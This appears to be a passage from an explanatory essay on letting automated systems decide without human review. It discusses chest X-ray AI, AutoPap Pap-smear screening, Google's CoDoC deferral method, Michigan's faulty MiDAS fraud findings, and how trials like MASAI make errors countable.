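Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, tested a commercial tool on 1,529 old chest X-rays from four Danish hospitals. Three specialists decided the right answers. The tool recognised 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% in the hospitals' original reports. Some of that gap may come from radiologists leaving minor findings out of their reports, but the tool also did better on X-rays with critical findings, recognising 99.8% compared with 93.5% in the reports.

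Besides those percentages, a hospital deciding whether the tool can work alone needs to know how many of the films it clears are abnormal. The tool cleared 130 films and ten of them were abnormal, which is a selective risk of 7.7%. The risk is that high because 72% of the patients had abnormal films, so even a tool that rarely misses an abnormality will clear few normal films for each abnormal one.

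The opposite happens when nearly everyone is healthy. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies and reconstructed most of their error counts from published accuracy figures. Four of the studies compare as follows:

| Patients | Films | Cleared by AI | Abnormal films among those cleared | Share of abnormal films missed |
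|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish hospitals | 1,529 | 8.5% | 7.7% | 0.9% |
| Visa applicants in the United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 0.08% | 3.8% |
| General population in India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 0.10% | 33% |
| Preventive checks in Moscow | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.09% | 0.1% |

The Indian system missed a third of the abnormal films, yet only 1 in 1,000 of the films it cleared was abnormal. A system that called every film normal would have been wrong about only 0.3% of the same people. Selective risk can therefore look excellent because a disease is rare, so a hospital should also ask what share of abnormal cases the system missed. These figures are easy to mix up. The review lists the Danish tool as clearing 28% of films, but it cleared 28% of the normal films.

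The Moscow study is the closest to routine use, since it followed new films as they arrived. Vasilev, Sychev and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence for sorting results of preventive radiological examinations*, set three commercial systems to miss as little as possible and found clinically significant errors in 0.05% of all films. The rate is nearly twice as high among the films sorted as normal, the only ones that would go without a reader. The reconstructed counts also include no false alarms among 260,058 films sorted as abnormal. That is hard to believe of systems tuned to miss so little, and it suggests that the checks covered only the films sorted as normal. The study shares several authors with the review, which calls such systems ready for clinical use. The 54.8% saving is still only potential, because the study ends by calling for new rules that would let AI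 work alone.

When the threshold is set to clear more films, the AI also misses more that have important findings. AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out 'unremarkable' chest x-rays?* reports a later Danish study that tested three thresholds. The AI cleared 24.5% of the films with no important findings while missing 0.1% of the films that had them, 47.1% while missing 1%, and 52.7% while missing 2%. Moving from the second threshold to the third doubles the misses but clears only about six more of every hundred unremarkable films.

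The study also found that the AI missed more critical findings than the radiologists when the threshold was set so that both missed about the same share overall. Plesner thinks this is because radiologists take the patient's circumstances into account. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A threshold on the image score can't reflect that history, but a rule based on the request form could send every such patient's X-ray to a radiologist.

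### A machine that cleared Pap smears

Since 1998, laboratories in the United States have been able to file some Pap smears, slides of cells checked for early signs of cervical cancer, without anyone looking at them. That year the Food and Drug Administration approved AutoPap for the initial screening of these slides. AutoPap ranked them by how likely they were to be abnormal, and a laboratory could file up to 25% of them, those with the lowest scores, unread. Staff read the rest, and AutoPap also selected slides for a second check.

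The regulator therefore approved the machine with a limit on the share of slides it could clear without human review. This guards against a laboratory raising the share to save more staff time, but fixing the share means that the score needed to clear a slide changes with the mix of slides.

MAVARIC, a large English trial published in 2011, later tested AutoPap's successor and a rival machine that only guided the human reader. For a large group of women, staff read the same slides both by hand and with a machine's help, which showed what each method missed. Reading with machine help found about 8% fewer serious abnormalities than reading by hand. But in routine screening, the slides that AutoPap's successor would have filed unread contained fewer than 1% of the serious abnormalities.

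Most of the loss thus seems to have occurred on slides that people reviewed with a machine directing them to particular areas. This casts doubt on the assumption that keeping a person involved is always safer.

### CoDoC, tested on old cases

The thresholds in MASAI and AutoPap are based only on the machine's score. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in 2023, is a form of learning to defer that also uses the clinicians' record. It needs the diagnostic model's score, the clinicians' verdict and the true outcome for each past case. It estimates the scores at which the model has been more reliable than the clinicians, uses the model's answer at those scores, and leaves the remaining cases to clinicians. It doesn't use the images or retrain the model, so a hospital could use it with software from a supplier.

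CoDoC cut false alarms by 25% without missing more cancers on old mammograms from the UK, where two radiologists read each scan and a further opinion settles disagreements. It would have reduced clinicians' work by 66%. For tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of the five commercial models tested.

The reduction in human review is larger for CoDoC than in MASAI, but it is only a forecast. The CoDoC study reused verdicts from radiologists who were routinely reading every scan, and they might judge differently if they saw only the referred ones. Replaying old cases is a good, inexpensive way to reject a poor threshold, but a hospital has to run a trial to find out whether a promising one works.

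### Fraud findings in Michigan

Benefit agencies have also removed human review, and the best-documented case went badly. In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system for detecting benefit fraud. When a claimant's records didn't match an employer's, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire. If they didn't reply in time, or gave an answer that the system treated as an admission, it could find them guilty of fraud without any official looking at the case. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits.

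The agency later reviewed the fraud findings that it had made up to August 2015:

| How the agency found fraud | Cases reviewed | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

MiDAS used fixed rules, so its failure did not come from a confidence threshold, which would at least have required the system to estimate how likely fraud was. It treated an unanswered questionnaire as evidence of fraud, even though the claimant might have moved house or stopped checking an old account. A sensible referral rule would have sent these cases to a person because information was missing.

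Cases with human involvement had a much lower error rate, but the two groups may have contained different kinds of case, and 44% is still very high. Officials who start from a computer's accusation have the same problem as the operators in the experiments on wrong suggestions. The review covered only people the agency had accused, so it can't show how much real fraud the system missed.

The agency could have found the problem in weeks by checking a random sample of 20 findings. If 85% of findings are wrong, a sample that size will almost certainly include at least 12 wrong ones. Instead, claimants had to discover the errors themselves, some after the state had taken their wages or tax refunds.

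### What made the errors countable

The Swedish researchers could count their errors because they had planned for it. They used a regional cancer registry to help identify cases, checked the patient records of every recalled woman, and confirmed each cancer from laboratory reports on tissue samples. They then waited two years for missed cancers to appear. Insurers have no comparable record of their overpayments.

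MASAI compared its threshold with full review over the same months in the same hospitals. A computer randomly assigned each scan to a group after the radiographer had taken it, and few women opted out. Before each session, the radiologists rolled a die to decide which group's scans to read, so the keener readers couldn't all choose the AI group. The team agreed in advance that they could stop the trial at a detection rate of 3 cancers per 1,000 women.

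All the scans came from one type of machine and one version of the software, so a given score meant the same thing throughout. This made the results clearer but limits where they apply. The radiologists worked at a single centre, and nearly all had years of experience.

A software update can change the effect of a threshold even when the threshold stays the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a later one. The share of cancers found at screening that scored 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%, so more of them would get two readers under the same rule. Among cancers diagnosed between screenings, the share stayed at about 45%. The later version was therefore better at recognising cancers that radiologists already found, but showed no sign of improvement on those they missed. The Royal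 College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* lists software updates among the reasons to keep checking a tool after a hospital installs it.

Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms to run new versions of the AI on them. Those runs will show which scans would cross the threshold, but not what a radiologist would have done after seeing a different score.

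The insurer could run a small trial. It would randomly split a set of claims in half, apply its 0.95 threshold to one half and have operators decide every claim in the other, then pay an independent assessor to establish the right answer for all of them. If operators get 5% of claims wrong, then based on its figures, the insurer should expect errors on about 2.3% of claims with the threshold. About 750 claims in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference of that size, and at 10,000 claims a month, the two groups together are less than a week's claims.
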